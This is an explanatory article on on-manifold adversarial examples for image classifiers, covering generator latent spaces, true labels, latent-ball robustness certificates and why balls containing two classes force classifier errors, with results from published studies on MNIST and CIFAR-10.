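# On-manifold adversarial examples and latent-space moves that change an image's true class

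## Generators, latent codes and true labels

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. In image classification, the ordinary method is to take an image the model classifies correctly and change its pixels, usually by too little for a person to notice. Around 2018, researchers also began to build adversarial examples with generative models, networks that turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. A small change to the code alters the whole picture in an orderly way, for example by tilting a handwritten digit, thickening its strokes or opening a loop. If the picture still shows the same digit but the classifier now gets it wrong, the picture is an on-manifold adversarial example. But the same kind of change can turn an 8 into a 9, in which case a classifier that switches its answer from 8 to 9 is correct. The main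 difficulty of the subject is determining whether the classifier was fooled or the digit changed, especially when someone claims to have proved that a classifier's answer never changes.

A classifier f takes an image x and returns one label f(x) from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A generator G takes a latent code z, a short vector of numbers, and returns an image G(z). The latent space is the set of all possible codes. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses codes of 10 numbers to generate handwritten characters of 28 × 28 pixels, which is 784 values.

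### How a generator learns its latent space

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G draws a random code z, typically from a normal distribution, and turns it into an image. The discriminator scores images and is trained to push the scores of real and generated images apart, while the generator is trained to produce images that score like real ones. Nobody decides in advance what each coordinate of z should control. Nearby codes give similar images because G is a continuous function. A plain GAN has no mapping from images back to codes, so finding the code of a particular scanned digit requires a search.

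A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has that route built in. Its encoder takes an image and outputs a normal distribution over codes, and its decoder takes a code and outputs an image, so the decoder is the generator. Training raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training images. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, give it for a conditional VAE, where y is some extra information such as a label:

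log p(x|y) ≥ E[log p(x|z,y)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|y))

The expectation E is over codes z sampled from the encoder q for x, so the first term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from those codes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it penalises the encoder for placing codes far from the prior p(z|y), the distribution that codes are sampled from when there is no image to encode. This penalty packs the codes of the training images into one region, so a point between two of them usually decodes to a plausible image.

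VAEs and GANs can also be combined. Stutz and his co-authors trained a VAE-GAN, whose decoder has to rebuild the input and also produce images that a discriminator accepts as real. They trained a separate one for each class, so the generator for "8" learned only from 8s. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) instead uses an auxiliary-classifier GAN, which has a single generator that takes the label as a second input. Training penalises images from which an extra classifier, trained alongside the generator, cannot recover the requested label. Both approaches are class-conditional, and they make it likely that G draws the requested class but don't guarantee it.

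### The data manifold and its approximation

The data manifold is the set of images that the data source could produce. For handwritten digits, it contains every image that some writer, pen and scanner could produce. This is a tiny part of all possible 28 × 28 images, most of which look like static. Researchers call the set a manifold because they assume it has few dimensions. Changing the slant or thickness of an 8 gives another image in the set, but nearly every other direction in pixel space leads out of it.

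Stutz and his co-authors tested this idea on FONTS, a dataset they built from the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The manifold is known because the process that generates the images is known. They made ordinary adversarial examples by changing pixels, then looked for the closest image that the process could have generated. It was almost always the original image, so the pixel changes were almost perpendicular to the manifold.

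The process that generates real images is unknown, and a trained generator only approximates their manifold because it learns from finitely many images under an objective that rewards good results on average. Even on FONTS, the VAE-GANs of Stutz and colleagues produced some malformed letters, and on CelebA face photographs most of the on-manifold adversarial examples were not very realistic. A generator can turn some codes into images that no writer would produce, and it may have no code for some real images. Wong and Kolter therefore compare a learned set of images with real data by searching the allowed codes for the one whose image is closest to a real example and recording the remaining error.

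For photographs, the manifold that a generator approximates is itself hard to define. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that different lenses distort images differently and that compression adds artefacts, so it is unclear whether a slightly degraded photograph still belongs to the manifold. They avoided the question by using an artificial dataset called Squiggles, whose images show curves that either cross themselves or do not. A latent code fixes 100 points on a curve, and a program uses those points both to draw the image and to compute the label.

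### The true label

The true label o(x) is the class that an image really shows. For Squiggles, a program computes it. For handwritten digits, no program is authoritative, so the true label is whatever people agree on when they look at the image. This dependence on human judgment is easy to miss in a dataset, where every image already has a label. A generated image has only the label that someone requested from the generator, which may differ from its true label.

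Some images have no true label. If G turns an unusual code into a smudge that shows no digit, f still returns one of its ten labels, and counting that label as an error would make the classifier look worse than it is. Song and colleagues define o only on legitimate images, those that look realistic to people, and they gave the online workers who labeled their generated images an "N/A" button for the rest. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, let o take any input and return a special value, ⊥, for those that nobody can label. The two definitions differ only in bookkeeping, and neither handles an image with more than one true label, such as the ImageNet photograph mentioned by Kindermans and Staats that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries.

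### Two definitions of a misclassified generated image

In the definition of Stutz and colleagues, an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y is a changed image x̃ that satisfies

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′.

Here p is the distribution the data come from, and p(y|x̃) is the probability that an image looking exactly like x̃ belongs to class y. For an attack to count, the classifier's label must change while the original label remains the most probable one. Their example of why the original label must remain the most probable puts every member of class 1 at the point 0 and every member of class −1 at the point ε. Moving an observation from 0 to ε changes the output of any accurate classifier, however small ε is, but it also changes the true class, so it is not an attack. They used this example to dispute an argument by Tsipras and colleagues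 that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because the adversary in that argument was also allowed to change the true class. They concede that the objection depends on accepting their definition.

The definition has two practical weaknesses. Nobody knows p for real images, and p(y|x̃) is undefined when x̃ has zero probability under the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge the second restriction, which means the definition doesn't cover any off-manifold images a generator produces.

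Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example much more broadly, as any legitimate image x with o(x) ≠ f(x). The definition requires no starting image and no limit on the size of the change. In their example, an attacker who could put stickers on a stop sign could also make a new one, in another font and size, that people recognise but the classifier does not. The definition also covers ordinary adversarial examples and test errors.

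The two definitions differ when the true label changes. If an 8 is changed into a 9 and f labels it 3, the result is an unrestricted adversarial example, since f is wrong about a legitimate image. It is not an on-manifold adversarial example, because the true label is no longer 8. The same is true if f labels the 9 as 8.

### Four outcomes of a latent move

If G(z) is a clear 8 that f labels correctly, adding a small vector ζ to the code z can remove the 8's tail. Stutz and colleagues found this edit among their on-manifold adversarial examples. The new image is still an 8 if only a stray end of the pen stroke is gone, but if the stroke that closed the lower loop is gone too, most people might read it as a 9.

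| | True label is still 8 | True label is now 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **f still returns 8** | Correct answer | Invariance-based adversarial example: f has missed a real change |
| **f returns something else** | On-manifold adversarial example | Correct if f returns 9; otherwise an unrestricted adversarial example |

An image that has turned into a smudge belongs in neither column, and one should set it aside before filling in the table.

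Running the classifier f is enough to find the row, but the column doesn't depend on f. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses this to divide a set of allowed images the same way for every classifier. The oracle-invariant set contains the images that keep the original true label, and the oracle-sensitive set contains those that lose it. Finding the column takes a person or a computable label. A program that searches for codes on which f changes its answer will therefore return everything in the bottom row, including cases where the new answer is correct.

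The top right cell is easy to overlook because the classifier's output does not change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a classifier that returns the same label for every image. This classifier never produces an example in the bottom row, so it looks perfectly robust, but it also misses every real change of class. The paper also demonstrates the failure on scanned digits in pixel space, where a minimal edit turned an 8 into a 3. The definition from Tramèr and colleagues adds that the new true label must not be ⊥, so destroying the digit does not count.

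### The latent-ball certificate

A latent-ball certificate is a proof of the following statement:

f(G(z + ζ)) = y for every ζ with ‖ζ‖ ≤ η

The code z is the centre of the ball, y is the label of the starting image and η is the radius. The norm ‖·‖ sets the ball's shape. The ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate, gives a box, and the ℓ2 norm gives a round ball. The proof covers all of the infinitely many codes in the ball, which sampling cannot do. In the table, it rules out the bottom row for every move of length up to η. The true label o does not appear in the formula, so the certificate does not rule out the top right cell. If the ball contains a code whose image is truly a 9, a certificate for 8 proves that f misclassifies that image.

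To prove such a statement, one treats G followed by f as a single network. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, did this for a line segment of codes instead of a ball. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and the codes in between decoded to the head at intermediate angles. They tried to prove that an attribute such as "is bald" keeps its value along the whole segment. The proof needs only a set that contains every generated image and on which f always gives the desired answer. Such a set is hard to choose because the generated images lie along a curve, and any convex set around them also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, a blur of two heads that G never produces. If the set includes too many extra images, the proof fails even if f is right on every generated image.

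Later work has kept the basic statement and changed the method of proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, add random normal noise to the code many times and take the label that f returns most often. If the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, this majority vote cannot change for any ζ of ℓ2 length up to

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.10, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R comes to about 0.13. The guarantee belongs to the majority vote and not to f itself, and because Zhang and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 1,000 noisy samples it holds with 95% confidence, not with certainty.

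The source of the label y matters as much as the proof. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the goal as verifying that the classifier outputs the correct label on every image in a set that a generator defines, which assumes that one label is correct for the whole set. Zhang and colleagues compare two classifiers and use the label both agree on as the reference, so no person has confirmed it. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also involves no human judgement. Its generator takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a camera view of a vehicle meant to be at that distance. The task is to prove that a discriminator's estimate of the distance stays close to the requested one. A successful proof shows that the two networks agree, but the vehicle in the picture could still be at a different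 distance.

All these statements are about generated images. The certificate does not cover a photograph that no code in the ball produces, however closely it resembles the images that are covered. This can include the original photograph. To certify f around a real image x, one encodes x as z, and G(z) reconstructs x with some error. The classifier may therefore be provably right about every image generated from a ball around z and still be wrong about x.

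## When a latent-ball certificate contradicts the true labels

Even a valid latent-ball certificate guarantees a wrong answer whenever the ball contains codes that generate images of two different classes.

### The proof, and the cap that follows from it

Suppose the ball of radius η around a code z contains two codes, a and b, that generate recognisable images with different true labels. For example, G(a) might be an 8 and G(b) a 9.

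1. A certificate on the ball proves that f returns one label y for every image generated from it, so f(G(a)) = y and f(G(b)) = y.
2. The true labels o(G(a)) and o(G(b)) differ, so y can equal at most one of them.
3. The classifier is therefore wrong about G(a), about G(b), or about both.

Conversely, a classifier that is right about every recognisable image returns o(G(a)) for code a and o(G(b)) for code b. It therefore gives two labels inside the ball, so no valid method can certify that its label is constant there.

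The argument holds for any norm, generator or method of proof. It also covers a majority vote over noisy copies of a code, because the vote still assigns one label to each code. Smudges that show no class don't count as a second class, since a perfect classifier may give them any label.

This caps the share of codes for which a perfect classifier can have certificates. The cap is p(η), the share of codes whose ball of radius η contains no change of true class. It holds for any verification method and never rises as η grows. We can also use the cap to check published results. If a classifier has certificates for a share C of the codes, and C is larger than p(η), then it errs somewhere inside at least a share C − p(η) of the balls. For example, if 87% of codes have certificates and only 60% of balls are free of class changes, the classifier is wrong somewhere inside at least 27% of the balls.

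Learning theorists have two error counts that separate these cases. Write h for a classifier, c for the true labelling and B(x) for the set of allowed changes to an input x. In the definitions of *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022), with the letters adapted, the two are:

exact in the ball: the probability that some x′ in B(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

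constant in the ball: the probability that some x′ in B(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x)

The first count compares each prediction with the true label of the changed input, and the second compares it with the label of the starting input. A latent-ball certificate controls only the second. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) points out that h can equal c everywhere and still have a positive constant-in-the-ball error, but that people use this count because computing it requires only the label of x. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, make the same observation about certified accuracy, noting that in practice evaluators rarely know the neighbours' labels and use the label of x for all of them. Reading a latent-ball certificate as a guarantee of correctness assumes that no allowed change alters the true label. *Reliable learning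 in challenging environments* (2023) states this condition explicitly, and the two counts agree when it holds.

Treating the starting label as correct by definition works badly for latent balls. It makes 8 the right answer for an image of a 9 that began as an 8, but the generator draws the same 9 whether someone reached its code from an 8 or from another 9. If the two balls overlap at that code, one requires the answer 8 and the other requires 9 for the same image. The definition makes sense when noise has damaged a picture on its way to the classifier. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) connects it to research on corrupted inputs, in which a classifier receives a damaged version of x and has to recover the original's label.

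### A ball that crosses a class boundary

Suppose that a latent code has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and that the generator draws class A wherever z₁ > 0 and class B wherever z₁ < 0. The code (0.2, 0) lies at distance 0.2 from the boundary. With the ℓ2 norm and a radius of 0.3, its ball is a disc that reaches z₁ = −0.1, so part of it is in class B. Write t = 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 for the distance to the boundary as a fraction of the radius. The share of the disc beyond the boundary is

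(arccos t − t√(1 − t²)) / π = (0.841 − 0.497) / 3.142 ≈ 0.110

or about 11%. A classifier with a certificate for A on this disc is wrong about all of that 11%.

For a code with n coordinates, cut the ball into slices parallel to the boundary. A slice at distance u from the centre, measured in radii, is itself a ball with one dimension fewer and a radius of √(1 − u²), so its volume is proportional to (1 − u²)^((n−1)/2). Adding up the slices beyond t and dividing by the sum of all slices gives

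share = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − u²)^((n−1)/2) du / ∫₋₁¹ (1 − u²)^((n−1)/2) du

For n = 10 and t = 2/3, the two integrals are 0.00496 and 0.773, so the share is 0.0064, or about 0.6%. If someone checks the ball by generating images from 100 random codes, the chance that none of them produces a class B image is (1 − 0.0064)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53. It takes about 470 draws to find one with 95% probability. With 100 coordinates, the share falls below one part in a hundred trillion, although the boundary is no further away and the certificate still covers the class B codes.

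The shape of the ball matters a lot here. The ℓ∞ ball is a box in which z₁ runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so one sixth of its volume is in class B in any number of dimensions, as long as the boundary stays perpendicular to the z₁ axis.

Some researchers accept a weaker standard that lets a classifier fail on a small part of the ball. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) gives tolerances from 1% to 50%. With a tolerance of 1%, a perfect classifier would fail in the two-dimensional example and pass in the ten-dimensional one, but only because class B takes up so little of the ball in ten dimensions.

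In this example, certification by noisy voting gives a perfect classifier a radius of 0.2, exactly the distance from the code to the class boundary. With noise of size σ, a noisy copy of the code stays in class A with probability p₁ = Φ(0.2/σ), and putting p₁ and p₂ = 1 − p₁ into the formula for the certified radius R gives R = 0.2 for every σ. A certified radius of 0.3 at this code would therefore mean that the underlying classifier puts the boundary in the wrong place.

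In the same example, if z₁ follows a standard normal distribution, about 23.6% of codes lie within 0.3 of the boundary, so a perfect classifier can have certificates for at most 76.4% of codes. A classifier that answers A only when z₁ > 0.3 mislabels 11.8% of codes. But it returns B throughout the ball of every class B code and A throughout the ball of every code with z₁ above 0.6, so it can have certificates with the centre's true label for 50% + 27.4% = 77.4% of codes, more than the perfect classifier. At a radius of 1, the perfect classifier's cap is 31.7%, while a classifier that answers A for every image has certificates with the centre's true label for 50% of codes. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the ball covers the whole input space and a constant function has the lowest constant-in-the-ball error.

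### Why a ball contains two classes

A ball can contain two true labels for three different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

The radius may be too large for the classes as they really are. In the example, the generator draws both classes perfectly and the classes don't overlap, yet a radius of 0.3 is too much for a code at distance 0.2. Handwritten digits are similar, since a short stroke is all that separates some 8s from 9s. Tramèr and colleagues define the safe limit in pixel space as the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation,

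ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : o(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

where y is the true label of x and ⊥ marks images that nobody can label. The corresponding quantity in latent space is the distance to a true class change, which researchers can estimate code by code. One radius for a whole dataset is unlikely to fit every code. In their 2019 experiments on digits, Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes much easier to turn into each other than others.

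The generator may also produce the wrong class, or nothing recognisable. If a generator given the label 8 sometimes produces a 3, the ball can contain a class change even if real 8s and 3s are far apart. Shrinking the radius doesn't help if the wrong image is at the centre. The error is harder to notice when every image in the ball is a 3. The ball then contains no class change, so the proof above gives no contradiction, but a certificate for 8 is wrong everywhere in it. If an image is unrecognisable, the certificate guarantees a label for something that has no correct label, which makes the guarantee look stronger without making any part of it false.

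Finally, the classes themselves may overlap, so that one image could belong to either. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but might show a dog from behind. The photograph doesn't contain enough information to decide, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on images like it. The Bayes error, β, is the rate of these unavoidable mistakes:

β = average of (1 − maxₖ p(k|x))

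Here p(k|x) is the probability that an image looking like x belongs to class k. An image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog adds ½ to the average. Zhang and Sun, however, require a robust classifier to be right about every label that can occur with the image, which no classifier can do if two labels can occur, so the image counts as a full failure. For K classes this gives

unavoidable robust error ≥ K/(K − 1) · β

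A Bayes error of 5% therefore means an unavoidable robust error of at least 10% with two classes and about 5.6% with ten. Images whose balls contain an ambiguous image also fail, which raises the error further. Zhang and Sun also prove that requiring one label over a whole ball amounts to training on data in which each class is blurred by the ball's radius, which can increase the Bayes error but never reduce it.

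Their criterion is so strict that an image that is a cat 99.9% of the time fails it, whereas a definition that takes the most probable class as the true label would call the image a cat. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and Sun calculated an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy, compared with 62.84% for the best certified training in 2023. But nobody knows the real class distributions, so they estimated them from the data with a standard smoothing method. Also in 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* a classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under a strong attack on the same dataset. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because an attack can miss errors and so overstate robustness. Still, the 67.49% is better treated as an estimate than as a proved limit.

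### Label-changing images in pixel space

Researchers first demonstrated the contradiction between robustness and true labels for changes to pixels. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the term invariance-based adversarial example in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They used invertible networks, which convert an image into an equally long list of numbers and can convert the list back. The classifier uses only one of these numbers per class. The researchers combined the class numbers of one image with the remaining numbers of another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

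This construction puts no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues later pointed out that without a limit, an attack on the final answer is trivial, because any digit the classifier already mistakes for an 8 would count as a changed version of every 8. The two papers that followed, by Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, have the same five authors and add a limit. Both use MNIST, a standard set of scanned handwritten digits. It was the only vision dataset for which anyone had trained classifiers that resisted large pixel changes.

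To turn an 8 into another digit while changing as few pixels as possible, they searched the training images with other labels, after removing the 20% least typical ones. They allowed each candidate a rotation of up to 20 degrees, a shift of up to 6 pixels, a shear of up to 20% and a resize of up to 50%, and kept the candidate closest to the 8. They then marked the pixels that differed by more than half the range from black to white and grouped them into clusters. Some clusters made the difference between an 8 and a 3, while others reflected only differences in handwriting. The program tried every subset of clusters and used a class-conditional GAN to score how plausible each result was as a digit of the new class. On average, this last stage halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images changed 25.9 of 784 pixels.

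The second construction limits how far each pixel can move (an ℓ∞ bound), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The researchers chose a suitable target class, such as 7 or 4 for an image of a 1, and moved every pixel towards an image of that class by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of them also edited 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Neither procedure uses the classifier under test. The researchers made one set of images, asked people what they showed, and then ran every classifier on those images.

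Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a label different from the original. On 100 unmodified digits, everyone agreed on 98, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The success rates in the 2020 paper were:

| Change to the image | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0), automated | 55% |
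| Each pixel by at most 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The first two rates are probably a little high for the 70% rule. The text of the 2019 paper reports 48 relabelled images for the few-pixel attack and 14 for the attack at 0.3, but its table gives 55% and 21%. The 2020 text reports 55 relabelled images, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 out of 100, whereas replacing 55 with 48 gives the correct total. The higher figures may come from a looser rule that both papers also use, under which the most common answer decides. With either set of figures, a perfect classifier could not be constant on many of these balls.

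### How the classifiers answered

The classifiers came from earlier work. Two were adversarially trained, meaning each training step first searched for a damaging change to the images within a fixed limit and then trained on the changed images. For one, the limit was 0.3 per pixel (ℓ∞), and for the other it was 2 on the overall length of the change (ℓ2). ABS (Analysis by Synthesis) and its variant Binary-ABS are other robust designs, and ℓ0 Sparse is a defence against changes to a few pixels. The undefended network was an ordinary ResNet-18.

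In the table, the first number in each cell is the classifier's accuracy under an ordinary attack of the given size, measured against the original label. The second is how often the classifier agreed with people on the images they had relabelled. An asterisk marks cases where the label-changing images went beyond the limits the defence was designed for.

| Classifier | ℓ0 (few pixels) | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
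|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% / 38% | 8% / 19%* | 0% / 27%* |
| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0% / 56%* | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16%* |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 2 | 40% / 27%* | 1% / 5%* | 0% / 19%* |

At radius 0.3, the two classifiers that best resisted ordinary attacks agreed with people on none of the relabelled images. At radius 0.4, Binary-ABS kept 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks but agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled images. Every robust classifier did worse than the undefended network in every column.

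The comparison with the undefended network is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 21% success rate is right, the column for 0.3 contains about 21 images, so the difference between 0% and 33% is about seven images. The undefended baseline in the 2019 paper also scored 0% at 0.3, no better than the robust models, and for few-pixel changes it scored 54%, compared with 58% for ABS. Better evidence comes from networks of the same design that Tramèr and colleagues trained with limits from 0 to 0.4 per pixel. The larger the limit, the better the network resisted ordinary attacks and the less often it agreed with people on relabelled digits. Even limits below 0.1 reduced agreement below the undefended level.

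The test most relevant to latent balls used a certified classifier, with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 automated images at that radius, it returned the original label 96% of the time. It matched the labels people now gave only 63% of the time, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. People had relabelled 37 of the 100 images, so a classifier that never changed its answer would score about the same. On the 50 hand-edited images, it matched people 12% of the time, which is about chance for ten classes.

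People relabelled 88% of the hand-edited images, so at least that share of the sampled balls contained a class change. A perfect classifier could therefore have certificates at 0.4 for at most about 12% of digits. The certified classifier had them for 87%, so it must make errors inside the balls of roughly 75% of digits. These figures are rough because they come from only fifty images, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The true limit may be lower than 12%, since failing to turn a digit into another class by hand doesn't prove that it's impossible.

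### The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues call a classifier excessively sensitive if it changes its answer when the true label has not changed, and excessively invariant if it keeps its answer when the true label has changed. They argue that no choice of radius prevents both. They start from the idea of a distance aligned with the true labels, under which any two images of the same class are closer together than two images of different classes.

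Pixel distances are not aligned with the true labels. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch clearly visible. Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image of another class. If the training radius is smaller than ε*(x), some images of the same class lie outside the ball around x, where the training gives no protection, and the classifier may get them wrong. If the radius is larger, the ball contains the image of the other class, and a classifier that is constant on the ball gets that image wrong.

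A distance aligned with the true labels would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classification itself. With such a distance, a classifier could store a single example of each class, give every new image the label of its nearest example, and never make a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

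More resistance to ordinary attacks need not bring more invariance, since a perfect classifier would be neither vulnerable to those attacks nor too invariant. The problem is the training target, which rewards a constant answer over a ball even when the true class changes inside it.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that a classifier can be this invariant and still score well on test images because some features predict the label in the dataset but don't define it. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than ½ predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't remove the pattern. In their simplified model, the true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +½ or −½. A second feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and almost always has the same sign as x₁ in the cleaned-up training data. A classifier that uses only x₂ has almost perfect accuracy, even when an attacker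 may change every feature by up to 0.99. But changing x₁ by just over ½ can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's output. The classifier is this accurate only because the two features rarely conflict in the cleaned-up data. MNIST has a similar gap, since its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and even an endless supply of such digits might not include the label-changing images.

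The 2019 paper has a simpler example. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white is unaffected by most changes smaller than about 0.5. But two images that look like a 1 and a 4 to a person can be identical after rounding, so the classifier must give them the same label.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a related problem at a pixel limit much smaller than 0.4. They studied CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the usual limit for that dataset and about 3% of the pixel range. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best classifier got wrong. They called an image valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people gave the same new label, so the benchmark had counted an arguably correct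 answer as an error. In the others, no object was clearly visible.

Removing the 727 images raised the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study had only three human raters, all of whom knew the project. It also examined only images the classifier got wrong, and the researchers assumed that people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. Any invariance-based adversarial examples would be among those 7,371, because the classifier keeps its original answer on them.

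### Training against both

Several groups have tried to reduce both faults at once. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) added a training term that removes class information from the numbers the classifier doesn't use. On a version of MNIST with a planted clue that disappears at test time, their network's error rate was 34.73%, compared with 73.80% for an ordinary ResNet. They didn't report how the method affects ordinary adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues combined adversarial training with random rotations and shifts of the digits. Their classifiers agreed with people more often on relabelled images, but those trained with large pixel limits still did worse than an undefended network.

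Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on label-changing images. They generated 500 such images with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, asked ten people to label them and used the most common answer as the label. They either trained a network on these images after normal training, or mixed them into adversarial training from the start. For the final test, they used the hand-edited digits from the 2020 study.

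| Training | Unmodified digits | Ordinary attacks, 0.3 | Label-changing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then label-changing images | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds at once gives the best compromise, but adversarial training alone is better against ordinary attacks, and ordinary training is better on label-changing images. If an attacker mixes the two kinds, combined training does best when between 43.0% and 89.8% of the attacks are label-changing images. None of the networks trained on label-changing images did better on them than the network that had never seen any. Scores also swung during training. The combined network reached 87% and 76% after 923 iterations, but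 Rauter and colleagues had no rule for stopping at that point. They tried one small network on one dataset, with images from a single algorithm.

When Rauter and colleagues used the generating algorithm's labels instead of people's answers, the ordinary network's accuracy on unmodified digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. Anyone who trains on generated images and trusts the label the generator was asked for takes a similar risk.

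### From pixel balls to latent balls

The proof and the cap apply unchanged to latent balls, since they use only the fact that a set contains two true labels. The argument about aligned distances also applies, because it covers every distance, including the distance between latent codes. If codes of the same class were always closer together than codes of different classes, one stored code per class would be enough to classify every generated image. Using a separate generator for each class avoids the problem in theory, because an 8 and a 9 then have codes in different spaces. This works only if the generator for 8 never produces a 9.

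A radius chosen in pixel space cannot be reused in latent space. A limit of 0.3 per pixel means the same thing for every image, but a latent distance of 0.3 can be a slight change of slant in one generator and a different digit in another. For the same reason, the 88% and 12% figures do not show how often a particular latent ball contains two classes.

The explanation for why invariant classifiers score well on test data is less certain to apply in latent space. In pixel space, it depends on a gap around the training images that contains no images of other classes. A VAE that encodes all classes into one space packs the training codes together, so the codes of two training images with different labels may well lie within η of each other. If they do, a classifier can't be constant on both balls and also fit both labels, so excessive invariance should show up as training errors. Comparing η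 with the distances between training codes of different classes would show whether this happens for a given generator. With a separate generator for each class, there are no such distances to compare.

Changing every pixel by 0.4 can produce a grey mixture of two digits, and when a few pixels were changed, people could not agree on how to label 18 of the 100 digits. A generator is more likely to produce a clean 9 that people can label easily, although it can also produce a malformed image.

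A synthetic experiment in the 2019 paper comes closest to the latent case, because every move stays on the data manifold and a formula gives the true label. The task is to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates, and its accuracy on test points is nearly 100%. An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates and enlarge the ten unused ones so that the point stays on the sphere. The classifier's answer changes but the true label doesn't, so the new point is an on-manifold adversarial example. Starting from the inner sphere, the attacker can leave the 490 coordinates alone and enlarge the other ten until the point is on the outer sphere, which changes the true label but not the classifier's answer.

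Each failure occurs on only one sphere. A search along the inner sphere finds no points where the classifier changes its answer, but the same classifier mislabels points on the outer sphere that an attacker can reach from the inner one.

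## Choosing the set of latent codes to certify

Before anyone can prove a certificate, someone has to choose which codes it will cover. The set should contain the changes a classifier is likely to meet, such as fog, a turned head or a slanted pen stroke. It should contain no change of class, since a classifier that gives one label to a mixed set is wrong on part of it. With S for the set of codes, y for the true label of the starting image and d for a distance between images, the two requirements are:

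coverage: for every intended changed image x̃, some z in S has d(G(z), x̃) ≤ δ

label preservation: for every z in S, o(G(z)) is either y or ⊥

Here δ is the acceptable error, and ⊥ again marks an image that nobody can label. Coverage needs one suitable code in S for each intended image, while label preservation must hold for every code in S. Adding codes to S can improve coverage but can never improve label preservation, so a designer who measures only coverage will tend to choose a set that is too large.

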